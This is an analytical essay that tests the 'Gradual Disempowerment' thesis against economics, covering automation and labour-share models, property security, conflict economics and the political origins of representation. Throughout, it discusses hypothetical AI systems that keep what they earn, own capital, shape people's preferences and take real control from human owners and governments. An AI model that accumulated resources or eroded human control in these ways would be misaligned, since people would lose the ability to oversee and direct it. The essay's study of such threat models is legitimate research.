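In the basic model, an owner who still worries about where this is heading could decline to delegate, but competition can make that difficult. In his exchange with Hanson, Christiano wrote that the child king is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to his own advisers on matters that have become too complicated for him to follow.

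An invented example with 100 firms shows how this works. Each owner gains 10 by replacing her staff with loyal AI. Each replacement also weakens people's collective influence over markets and government, a loss of 20 shared equally among the 100 owners. An owner who acts alone gains 10 and loses 0.2, so she goes ahead. When all of them do so, each gains 10 and loses 20, leaving her 10 worse off than at the start. An owner is still free to decline, but if the other 99 go ahead, she ends up 19.8 worse off than at the start.

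Economists have understood this sort of trap since the 1980s, when John Vickers, and separately Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, studied competing firms whose owners delegate decisions to managers. When firms compete over how much to produce, each owner gains by rewarding her manager partly for sales, which makes the firm more aggressive. The managers do what their contracts encourage, yet all the firms earn less than if no owner had done this. Customers benefit from the lower prices, though, so a loss to the principals isn't necessarily a loss to society. The AI argument therefore works only if delegation causes a harm that lower prices don't make up for.

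Recent papers on AI delegation account for harms of this kind. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models a user's right to let an AI agent operate her account on an online platform. The agent may serve her well while ignoring harms to the platform and other people, such as congestion and lost privacy, so the paper proposes protecting only agents that meet verifiable safety requirements. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) asks when competitive markets would still be efficient if AI delegates did the trading. One condition is that the prices a principal faces must include the cost of any gap between her delegate's aims and her welfare.

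Delegation can also make people cooperate better. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) discusses a game in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough to prevent it. Delegating to preset software agents improved the group's chances, although other studies have found that delegation makes people more selfish or more willing to cheat. The effect of delegating to AI therefore depends partly on what the agents are built to do.

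The owners may also keep their formal powers while losing real ones. In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI systems that choose which options managers see. The managers still approve every decision, but the system has already determined most of the options they choose from.

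A model with many principals and an externality covers a good deal of the argument, including the loyal agents and the owner who can't escape the loss by holding out. The standard remedy is a tax on each replacement. A tax of 20 would stop all 100 owners, since none would pay 20 to gain 10. Economists usually assume that a government could impose such a tax if the people who bear the loss wanted it to. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that part of what people lose is their influence over that government, so each replacement makes the tax a little less likely. Support for this claim would have to come from a theory of why governments respond to their citizens, because principal-agent theory gives no reason to believe it.

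## The economics of automation and the fall of labour's share

A salesperson replaced by software may find better-paid work, because cheaper selling lets firms expand and hire, or software may do the other jobs too. Economists have modelled both outcomes, and most of their models track the *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. Kulveit and colleagues took much of their economic argument from this research.

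### The task-based model

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a collection of tasks. To make and sell a shirt, a firm needs a design, yarn, weaving, accounts and a way to find customers. Either people or capital, which here includes both machines and software, can do each task. Technology then affects workers in three ways:

- *Displacement*: capital takes over tasks that people used to do. This always lowers labour's share of the industry's income.
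- *Productivity*: automation cuts costs, so firms produce more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do.
- *New tasks*: technology also creates work that people do better than machines, such as designing software. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the *reinstatement effect*, and it always raises labour's share.

American farming went through the first of these quickly. As horse-drawn reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870, labour's share of farm income fell from 33% to 17%. But the country's total demand for labour rose, because much of the economy's activity moved from farms to industry, where labour's share was higher and grew from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890.

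A highly productive machine can be better for workers than a mediocre one. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for those that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, such as automated customer service. These displace workers but add little to output, so they create little demand for workers elsewhere.

### A falling share and a rising wage

In their model, labour's share of income is

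1 / (1 + [(1 − Γ)/Γ] × (r/w)^(1−σ)),

where Γ is roughly the fraction of tasks that people do, w is the cost of getting a unit of work from people, r is the cost of getting it from capital, and σ measures how easily firms can replace one task with another.

The simplest case is σ = 1. If a task becomes half as expensive, firms buy twice as much of it and spend the same amount. Each task therefore keeps a fixed share of total spending, which goes to whoever does the task. The exponent is zero, so prices drop out and labour's share is Γ. If all tasks have equal weight, Γ is one minus the automated fraction.

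Suppose automation rises from 40% to 90% of tasks while output grows tenfold and the number of workers stays the same:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by machines | 40% | 90% |
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Labour's share | 60% | 10% |
| Total wages | 60 | 100 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 900 |

The average wage rises by two thirds even though labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, workers who own no capital suffer relative but not absolute disempowerment.

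This result depends on the assumption that output grows tenfold. Total wages rise only if output grows more than sixfold. If it grew fivefold, they would fall from 60 to 50. At 99% automation, output would have to grow sixtyfold to keep total wages at 60.

Labour's share may also fall less than in this example. Acemoglu and Restrepo use σ = 0.8 for their main estimates, which means firms can't switch away from expensive tasks as easily. If people did a tenth of the tasks and their work cost ten times as much as the machines' work, labour's share would be about 15% instead of 10%.

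### Machines that replace workers

Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, to explain why AI might differ from earlier machines. Machines first took over much of people's physical labour and then much of their routine data processing, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that each time, large areas of work remained that only people could do.

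In slides for a 2018 conference, Korinek and Stiglitz named the two sides of this debate by how optimistic each is about the technology. "Techno-pessimists" expect AI to be one more wave of automation, with nothing special to worry about in the long run. "Techno-optimists" expect it to replace people even at thinking, which would make human labour redundant.

Korinek and Stiglitz start from an ideal case in which everybody has perfect insurance against new technologies, so anything that increases total output makes everybody better off. In reality nobody has such insurance, so inventors may keep much of the gain, and a new technology may also lower wages while raising income from other sources, such as capital. But they argue that, under plausible conditions, a government could compensate the losers through taxes that don't discourage production, even if machines came to dominate human labour.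 Whether a government would still choose to compensate them in that case is a political question.

They end by speculating that machines of superhuman intelligence might bring humanity to a "Malthusian destiny". Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until most people have barely enough to live on. Machines could multiply much faster than people, and they also need land, energy and minerals. If owners keep building machines as long as each one pays for itself, the added demand may push the price of those resources beyond what people can afford.

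As Duvenaud warned, this can happen even when incomes rise. If the workers in the table used to spend 20 of their 60 on food, and competition for land made food six times as expensive, the same food would cost 120, which is more than the 100 they would earn.

### Wages that rise and then collapse

Artificial general intelligence (*AGI*) usually means AI that can do every task people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy approaching it. They divide all work into tiny, unchanging tasks and rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. In an automated task, a unit of capital is as good as a unit of labour. The tasks complement one another, so too little of one holds back the rest. They also assume that markets are competitive, everybody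 works, and a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital.

The assumption that tasks never change removes the reinstatement effect. Korinek and Suh defend it with the example of prompt engineering, the seemingly new task of writing good instructions for an AI system. It consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did long before. If machines can do every component task, they can also do any new job that combines them. This argument is strong, but only if AI can in fact do every component task well.

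In this model, automation raises wages at first. People concentrate on the tasks machines can't do, and their work becomes more valuable because all other production depends on it. Eventually too few such tasks remain to occupy everybody. With K units of capital and L of labour, that happens when machines can do a fraction K/(K + L) of all tasks. Some people then have to do the same tasks as machines, and competition pulls everybody's wage down to what it costs to use an equivalent machine.

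The fall can be abrupt. In an example with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. Wages climb steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated, then, starting at around 83%, fall by about 85%. A worker in that economy could be paid very well for decades before the fall and take it as evidence that automation was good for her.

More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and saving. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

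| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and some always remain | They rise for ever, roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of hard ones | They collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

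With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, the wage starts at about 1.4 units of output and falls to 0.5 under full automation, a drop of nearly two thirds. The household in their model is still much richer by then, because it owns the machines and the economy is growing by 18% a year.

Wages can also grow for ever while labour's share vanishes. If machines took over 12% of the remaining human tasks each year, the same parameters would have wages growing by 12% a year in the long run and output by 18%. Workers' pay would double about every six years and still shrink towards nothing as a share of income. (The March 2024 version of the paper gives the limit of labour's share in this case as one, which must be a slip, since output outgrows wages.)

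The outlook is worse if production needs something in fixed supply. Korinek and Suh added a factor of this kind, such as minerals, to their most favourable scenario and gave it a 10% share of output. Wages then peaked after about 10 years, and labour was no longer scarce after 25, even though people still had tasks that no machine could do.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks at where such an economy would end up. He mainly assumes that AI becomes able to do all valuable work, given enough computing power ("compute"), and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes that markets are competitive and that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In his model, even a therapist's human touch is replaceable if the AI therapist is brilliant enough and always available.

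Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, and *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Growing food and producing energy are probably bottlenecks, while live performance may be supplementary. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because the compute needed to automate it is worth more elsewhere.

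If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to do everything that people do, and A is what a unit of compute produces. A worker earns A times the compute that she saves. She can't earn more, because an employer would use the compute instead. People who do supplementary work face the same ceiling and earn less than it.

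Labour's share is therefore H/(Q + H). If people's work is worth 100 units of compute and the economy has 900, they receive 10% of income. If compute grows to 99,900, their share falls to 0.1%, though their pay is the same. H can't grow much without more people or greater skill, so labour's share tends to zero as compute grows.

But Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as they used to, they would earn their old wages. So if a competitive economy employs them outside that zone, they must be producing at least as much there.

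That seems to contradict Korinek and Suh, in whose model wages end up far below where they started. The results differ mostly because the models have different starting points. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no compute, and all its income is wages. Korinek and Suh start from something like the present, in which workers already have a lot of capital to work with. In their model, the wage under full automation equals what people would produce with no machines at all, so a worker who moved to an AI-free zone would be no worse off than before only if she had already been working without machines. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other finite resources, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

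His title comes from a thought experiment. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes nobody would miss us. Most income would go to the owners of compute. He suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

### What *Gradual Disempowerment* borrows

Much of the economic section of *Gradual Disempowerment* comes from this research or follows from it:

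| Claim by Kulveit and colleagues | Where economists have it | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier machines left people other work to move into, and AI may not | Korinek and Stiglitz | Borrowed, with a citation |
| Wages may rise at first and then collapse | Korinek and Suh | Borrowed, with a citation |
| Labour's share may tend to zero while people stay well off | Task-based models | Follows without a new premise |
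| AI may outbid people for land and energy | Korinek and Stiglitz on the "Malthusian destiny" | Close counterpart, not cited for this point |
| AI systems may come to control resources and decide what the economy produces | Not in these models | Needs a new premise |

The only figure in that section shows wages growing, then collapsing as the fraction of unautomated tasks falls to zero. According to its caption, the figure was inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, and the caption's wording is very close to theirs. Kulveit and colleagues call the figure a simplified model of one potential future, but they don't mention Korinek and Suh's scenarios in which wages recover or rise for ever. A reader could easily mistake the collapse for Korinek and Suh's forecast, when it is the result of one assumption about how hard the hardest tasks are.

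By the test of whether a claim needs a new premise, these forecasts about wages and labour's share apply existing economics.

Kulveit and colleagues do go further on one point. They write that existing debate, citing Korinek and Stiglitz, often focuses on AI concentrating power in a few human hands, and that a great deal of power might instead pass to AI systems. The models above don't imply this. In Korinek and Suh's model, labour's share could fall to zero without people losing control of any spending, because people would still own all the machines. Whether people lose influence also depends on who owns and directs the capital, which these models mostly hold fixed.

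Another of their mechanisms is "anticipatory disinvestment". If people expect machines to take over a profession, they may stop training for it, and employers may stop paying for the training. The supply of skilled people would then shrink before the machines were ready, which would make automation more urgent. Korinek and Suh keep the supply of labour constant, so their model leaves this out, but an economist could add it without much trouble.

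### Labour's share in the United States

Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century. They cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 listed a stable labour share among the basic facts of economic growth.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates make that stability look more like a coincidence than a law. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.70% a year, and new tasks raised it by about 0.35%. Between 1947 and 1987, the figures were 0.48% and 0.47%. Automation had therefore sped up, and the creation of new tasks had slowed, well before the current generation of AI. These estimates are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo assume competitive markets and attribute to automation any fall in an industry's labour share that the prices of labour and capital can't explain. A rise in firms'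 power to overcharge customers could therefore also be counted as displacement.

The share has since fallen further. American workers' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues' 60% measures something different, so the ten-point gap between the two figures does not show how far labour's share has fallen.

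The 49.6% belongs to an official series that counts only the pay and benefits of employees. It leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, which the data behind the 60% include. FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the annual figures from 1929 to 2024:

| Year | Employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income |
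|---|---|
| 1929 | 49.5% |
| 1970 (the peak) | 58.4% |
| 2000 | 56.6% |
| 2020 | 54.6% |
| 2022 | 51.7% |
| 2024 | 51.9% |

So 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since 1929, when the share was just under half. The headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) uses the wrong denominator, because the measure is a share of gross domestic income. Gross domestic product adds up spending on what the country produces, while gross domestic income adds up what people and firms earn from producing it. The two totals should match but differ slightly in practice.

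The Bureau of Labor Statistics has another measure of labour's share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that this measure fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It fell much more than the series for employees' pay, which has also reached a historic low.

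Some analysts think the alarm is overdone. ITIF's *the false panic over workers declining share of income*, from a technology policy think tank, points out that national income includes the rent homeowners would receive if they let their homes. Between early 2015 and early 2026, rental income rose by 92% and wages and salaries by 68%, which the think tank attributes to a housing shortage. An older analysis, the Heritage Foundation's *Labor's Share of Income Little Changed Since 1948*, adjusted for self-employment and depreciation and found that labour's share stayed between 67% and 71%. Such adjustments substantially affect the level of the share, but they don't remove the recent fall in the Bureau's measure, which already allows for self-employment and covers only businesses.

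Employees' share fell by 2.9 points between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and by 2.3 points between 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. So although Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) notes that the fall came amid the AI boom, the timing is weak evidence that AI caused it. A widening gap between displacement and new tasks in the industries that use AI most would be stronger evidence, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates stop in 2017.

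## Property, consumption and preferences in economic models of advanced AI

If nearly all of an economy's income comes from machines, people's influence over the economy depends mostly on what they own and whether they can keep and direct it. Growth models usually take these conditions as given. In Korinek and Suh's model, one household owns every machine and nobody tries to take them away.

In a February 2026 essay, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that economists writing about AGI let a few quantities change but keep the structure of the economy fixed, and that most of the resulting models are irrelevant or misleading. He thinks the mathematics is usually right but objects to the assumptions: that property is secure, that consumers are human, that their preferences are stable and their own, that we can count the firms, and that labour and capital are distinct.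 If economists have never questioned these assumptions, structural AI risk research adds something by dropping them.

### An economy with property rights in place

Kulveit named two examples of the work he was criticising, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Trammell and Patel revisit Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because each worker could use only so many tools, so as capital accumulated its returns fell and wages rose. But they argue that once robots can use the tools instead, nothing will correct the concentration of wealth.

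Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. They estimate that it is well over 0.9 for shares in public companies, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of the shares and the poorer half own 1%. These shares stand to gain more from automation than a modest house does. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that the tax would require international agreement because robot factories can be built anywhere.

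Patel and his co-author say at the outset of their essay that they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model. Kulveit accepts narrow analyses of this kind when their assumptions are clearly marked, but he complains that the conclusions spread more widely than the caveats. His complaint is fair here. When Patel shared the essay, he did not mention property rights and wrote that full automation would probably lead to ever-increasing inequality, with the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors "controlling all the galaxies".

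Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* lists the premises left unstated in the essay it responds to: people keep holding most of the capital, they make sensible decisions about it even though machines outthink them, and the law protects property on any scale. He thinks the essay's conclusion is basic maths if those premises hold, but that inequality among humans is the wrong thing to worry about if they don't.

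Mowshowitz also quotes a defence from the economist Brian Albrecht, who says he has no good intuition about galaxies in a thousand years and so thinks it reasonable to build from the basics. That seems a fair starting point, since it is hard to judge how much secure property matters without knowing what would happen if property were secure.

Kulveit makes a harsher criticism, calculating that an analysis with ten crucial assumptions, each 60% likely to be right, holds in only 0.6% of possible worlds (0.6 to the power of ten). This calculation requires the assumptions to be independent and the result to fail if any one of them is wrong. The second condition is often untrue. For example, labour's share of income can fall to almost nothing whether or not the consumers are human.

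### Insecure property

Owning something often means that a state or company has recorded your ownership in a database, and that the state is able and willing to enforce that record. Kulveit argues that anyone who assumes property is secure is therefore also assuming something about who governs.

Institutional economists have studied the security of property for decades. Douglass North made secure property central to his explanation of why some countries grew rich, and in 1989 he and Barry Weingast argued that English investors became safer once Parliament could restrain the king. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) draws on Jeffrey Winters' argument that the very rich in democracies no longer defend their property themselves and rely instead on an impersonal bureaucracy. The safety of their wealth then depends on how reliable that bureaucracy is, whether people or AI systems staff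 it.

Economists of conflict drop property rights altogether. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas modelled people who must choose between producing things and fighting over them. In a simple version, two sides start with 100 units of resources between them. Each side splits its resources between production and force, all the output goes into a common pot, and the sides divide the pot in proportion to their force. Suppose human owners start with 70 and a state run largely by machines starts with 30:

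| | Owners spend on force | State spends on force | Owners end with | State ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unit buys both sides the same force | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A unit buys the state 81 times as much force | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

In the first case the owners gain nothing from having started richer. Hirshleifer called this the *paradox of power*. The poorer side often fights harder because it has more to gain from taking than from producing. In the second case the owners spend most of their wealth defending it and keep almost none. We get this result by changing one number in the older theory, so the idea that ownership may not protect people from a far more powerful rival is an application of conflict economics to AI.

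Trammell and Patel do consider where power comes from. They cite Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to masses of workers who could organise, and they accept that AI would remove that source. But they suggest that the ability to destroy things also gives people power, and that with some imagination a society might keep this ability widely shared without letting it become catastrophic. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit replied that engineered viruses threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that if the threat did work, the state would have a strong motive to shrink or confine the population that posed it. His reply is persuasive and relies on ordinary reasoning about incentives.

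In the discussion of his *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asked why property rights would matter more after automation, given that the economy already depends on them completely. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Full automation would put everybody in the pensioner's position. Economists already call a worker's skills *human capital*, which is much harder to confiscate than a bank account. But a growth model in which nobody confiscates anything can't show what people lose when they can no longer fall back on their skills.

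### Machines that consume

In standard models, firms make profits for human owners, who spend them on things they want. Kulveit argues that if AI systems owned capital and had goals of their own, their spending on those goals should count as consumption.

An economist could model this by adding a second kind of household with different tastes. Production would then shift towards what the machines bought, in proportion to their spending. The mathematics would be routine, and economists have begun to consider the question. Patel interviewed Trammell and Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, in 2026 and asked what would follow if some humans or AIs valued accumulating wealth for its own sake.

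It is harder to say whether AI systems would have anything to spend. Davidson expects that people could copy them so cheaply that competition would push their wages down to the cost of the computing they run on, leaving them nothing to save. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that by the same reasoning no company could grow, yet some companies earn more than their costs and reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that wages would probably not fall quite that far. Even a small surplus can become significant if its owner reinvests it for long enough.

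### Preferences that somebody else can change

Kulveit compares people living among much more capable systems to a five-year-old living with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. Societies protect children with special laws for this reason, and he thinks adults might come to need similar protection. In that case, it would make little sense for an economic analysis to start by assuming that consumers have settled preferences of their own.

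Economists do have models of changing preferences, and Kulveit cites one of the best known, by Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier. In this model, parents try to pass on a trait such as a religion, and if they fail, the child copies someone from the wider population. Suppose every adult holds the same belief and parents succeed 40% of the time. The belief survives because children whose parents fail copy it from someone else.

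Now suppose that machines produce most of what children encounter outside the family, so that only a tenth of it carries the belief. The share of the next generation who hold it is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 46%. If parents without the belief pass on its absence equally well, the share falls to 24% in the following generation and eventually settles at 10%, the same as the belief's share of what children encounter outside the family. Bisin and Verdier also let parents in a minority try harder to pass on their views, which can slow the decline or stop it.

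In the original model, the outside influence comes from the population, so a belief that everybody holds can't fade. To produce the decline in this example, we have to assume that something other than people can supply the influence. This small new premise makes the claim about preferences an extension of the older theory, whereas the claim about property was an application of it.

### Firms and workers that can be copied

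To model competition, economists need to know how many competitors there are. Suppose nine firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the number of units they sell. If each firm chooses its output independently, the standard model gives a price of $10. If they act as one firm, the price is $50. If copies of one AI system run all nine firms, it is unclear which price to use. Economists have long studied collusion, but usually between parties they could tell apart.

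AI may also change the size of firms. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because giving orders is sometimes cheaper than buying in the market, and that a firm stops growing where the two cost the same. Kulveit points out that AI could make both much cheaper, so we know from Coase's theory which costs to compare, but not whether firms will grow or shrink.

AI blurs the line between labour and capital for a similar reason. Owners can buy machines and multiply them, while workers belong to nobody and their numbers change slowly. An AI system might multiply like a machine and make decisions like a worker. Kulveit notes that slavery already confused the two categories, and economic historians have long counted enslaved people as part of their owners' wealth. The models of Korinek and Suh and of Restrepo also blur the line, though the machines in them always have owners.

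Copying matters most for *comparative advantage*, the principle that people can gain from trading even with someone who is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or 100 letters in an hour, and a person can write one report or ten letters. The AI gives up a whole report for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. So if hours of AI work are scarce, it makes sense to leave the letters to the person.

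But suppose a firm can start another copy of the AI for 10 cents an hour, so that each letter costs a tenth of a cent. A person who writes ten letters an hour can then earn at most one cent an hour. The principle still holds, but it no longer helps her. Kulveit thinks a realistic wage might be 10,000 times below the legal minimum, and that at such rates the trouble of dealing with a human could make her not worth employing.

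Economists who model full automation already account for copying. Each copy of an AI needs compute, and in Restrepo's model a worker's wage can't exceed the value of the compute needed to do the same work. That value could be high if compute has better uses elsewhere, so copying doesn't necessarily make wages tiny. Kulveit's criticism therefore applies much more to people who cite comparative advantage as a reassurance than to these models.

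Kulveit says only that the most common approach is wrong, not that no economist has thought about these issues. Most of his individual points apply or slightly extend ideas that economists have had since Coase. His more original suggestion is that several assumptions could fail at once and make one another's failure worse. For example, machines that own money could shape what voters want, while voters decide who keeps their property. His essay argues for models of this kind but doesn't supply one. An economist who commented on it agreed with nearly everything, but wrote that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups and that publishing academic papers on transformative AI is "a nightmare". The shortage of such models may therefore be due more to the journals than to any limit in economics.

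### If AI serves its owners faithfully

In 2025, AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Fabien Roger objected that if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, the owners would keep their share of the economy. They argued that this would concentrate power in a few human hands rather than disempower everyone.

If one family owns 60% of all capital and another owns 40%, both save at the same rate, and equally good AI advisers earn each of them 30% a year, their shares will be the same after a century. Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, describes an argument of this kind for permanent inequality after AGI, in which humans own everything throughout.

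Davidson developed the objection more fully. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, copying keeps those wages low, and a government could tax them at more than 50%. He also denies that competition would force people to let AI systems own anything, because an owner could compete by letting her AI make as much money as possible for her without ever checking in. As for the state, he doesn't see why a few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies, each with a truthful adviser, would fail to notice that they were losing control or fail to make a deal to prevent it. He guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment.

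Kulveit and his co-authors, among them Duvenaud, David Krueger and Raymond Douglas, reply in several ways, one of which is to ask whom the AI is loyal to. A government's AI systems might serve the president personally, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and most of the state would resist that. Or they might serve the state as an institution, in which case the humans at the top would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. Kulveit compares this to Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its distant predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but he has almost no say over the money it collects in his name today.

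A reader objected that kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to Louis XVI. The example shows that formal power can become empty, but it is poor evidence that this happens without conflict.

Another reply is that people may choose badly even with good advice. A ruler might accept a bargain in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gives up control of his AI. If enough rivals accept such bargains, he may have to do the same to keep up. Or loyal systems may turn out slower or less capable than disloyal ones, so competition leads people to use disloyal systems even though they know how to build loyal ones. This is quite plausible, but it doesn't answer the objection, which assumed that the AI people actually use is loyal.

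The objection therefore still holds for owners, but it gives little reassurance to people who own nothing. Davidson agrees that markets and cultural change could cause most people to lose influence without anyone deliberately seizing power. The remaining dispute is whether owners would lose control too. This is a problem for *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Trammell and Patel can derive the concentration of wealth from Piketty's economics, and the claim that owners would lose control, which does go beyond older work, has the weakest support.

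### Owning without controlling

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) makes the most developed argument that owners would lose out too. It compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became a minor force within a century or two, even though they had seemed ideally placed to dominate the new economy. They had controlled politics and owned most of the capital, and industry needed enormous investment.

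Millidge thinks landowners failed partly because land was the wrong kind of capital. The highest returns came from factories and railways built by newcomers, who often started with a small loan and then reinvested their profits. Landowners couldn't just buy a share of every business, and even today an index fund holds mostly established companies. Trammell and Patel similarly observe that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In 2025 one of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Landlords also couldn't charge an industrialist all that a site was worth to him, because only he knew what a factory would earn there.

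Small losses in owners' share of wealth add up when an economy grows quickly. Suppose that each time total wealth doubles, existing owners get half of the new wealth and newcomers get the rest. With each doubling, the original owners' share falls to three quarters of what it was. After ten doublings, they hold less than 6% of total wealth but are about 58 times richer than when they started. Millidge likewise expects people to live much better during this process than they do now.

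Readers of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed its historical claims when the essay was reposted on the forum LessWrong. One pointed out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the survivors and leaves out the French royal family and the many minor nobles whose estates disappeared.

A bigger problem is that the newcomers of the Industrial Revolution worked for themselves. One commenter asked readers to imagine that aristocrats who held a given share of the capital had also had that share of all industrialists and workers devoted entirely to making them richer. Those aristocrats would presumably have done very well. Trammell and Patel similarly expect new fortunes to stop displacing old ones once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Millidge's dilution therefore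 requires AI systems that keep what they earn. He sees little direct economic incentive to build such systems, but fears that people will do so by mistake, out of malice or by gradually granting AI more autonomy.

Millidge's remaining argument, which doesn't depend on who gets the profits, is the principal-agent problem between shareholders and managers. Someone with shares in 500 companies can't watch any of them closely, so ownership usually brings little control. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made this point about American corporations in 1932. Millidge adds that investors would have even less control if the managers were AI systems that thought faster than the investors and worked in industries the investors didn't understand. If those systems were loyal, though, investors would get the results they wanted without understanding how.

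Ownership and control can already be separated, as they are at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than its investors, can elect a majority of the board, and the trustees have no financial stake in the company. But the trustees are people, so Anthropic is not yet an example of the case Millidge describes, in which owners lose control to machines.

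## Taxation, war and the origins of representation

A tax on automation, a universal income and secure property all require a government that wants to provide them. Political scientists have two closely related accounts of why governments came to serve people outside the ruling circle. In *fiscal contract* theories, rulers grant representation or services in return for taxes. In *bellicist* theories, preparing for and fighting wars built modern states and forced rulers to bargain with their subjects. Both attribute people's political influence to rulers' need for their money or military service, which is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues call implicit alignment.

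### War and bargaining

The best-known bellicist is the American sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote in 1975 that "war made the state, and the state made war". In Tilly's account, a ruler with a dangerous neighbour needs soldiers, food and money, and people resist the officials he sends to collect them. He can crush the resistance, which is expensive, or win cooperation by granting concessions such as law courts or an assembly that approves taxes. The officials he hired for one war tend to stay on after it, so the state grows.

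In 1297, Edward I of England was fighting in both Flanders and Scotland and had run short of money. His barons and clergy resisted the taxes he demanded, and his government had to confirm Magna Carta and promise not to raise such taxes again without the consent of the realm.

War didn't lead to representation everywhere, and Tilly explained the difference by the resources available to rulers. In the Dutch Republic, merchants held much of the wealth, and the state had to bargain with them for loans and taxes. Russia had few cities and little trade, so the tsars took recruits and revenue from the peasants by force, and gave landlords power over serfs in return for the landlords' help. Both states badly needed their people, so a ruler's need leads to representation only where bargaining is easier than coercion. AI could change which of the two is easier, as well as how much rulers need their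 people.

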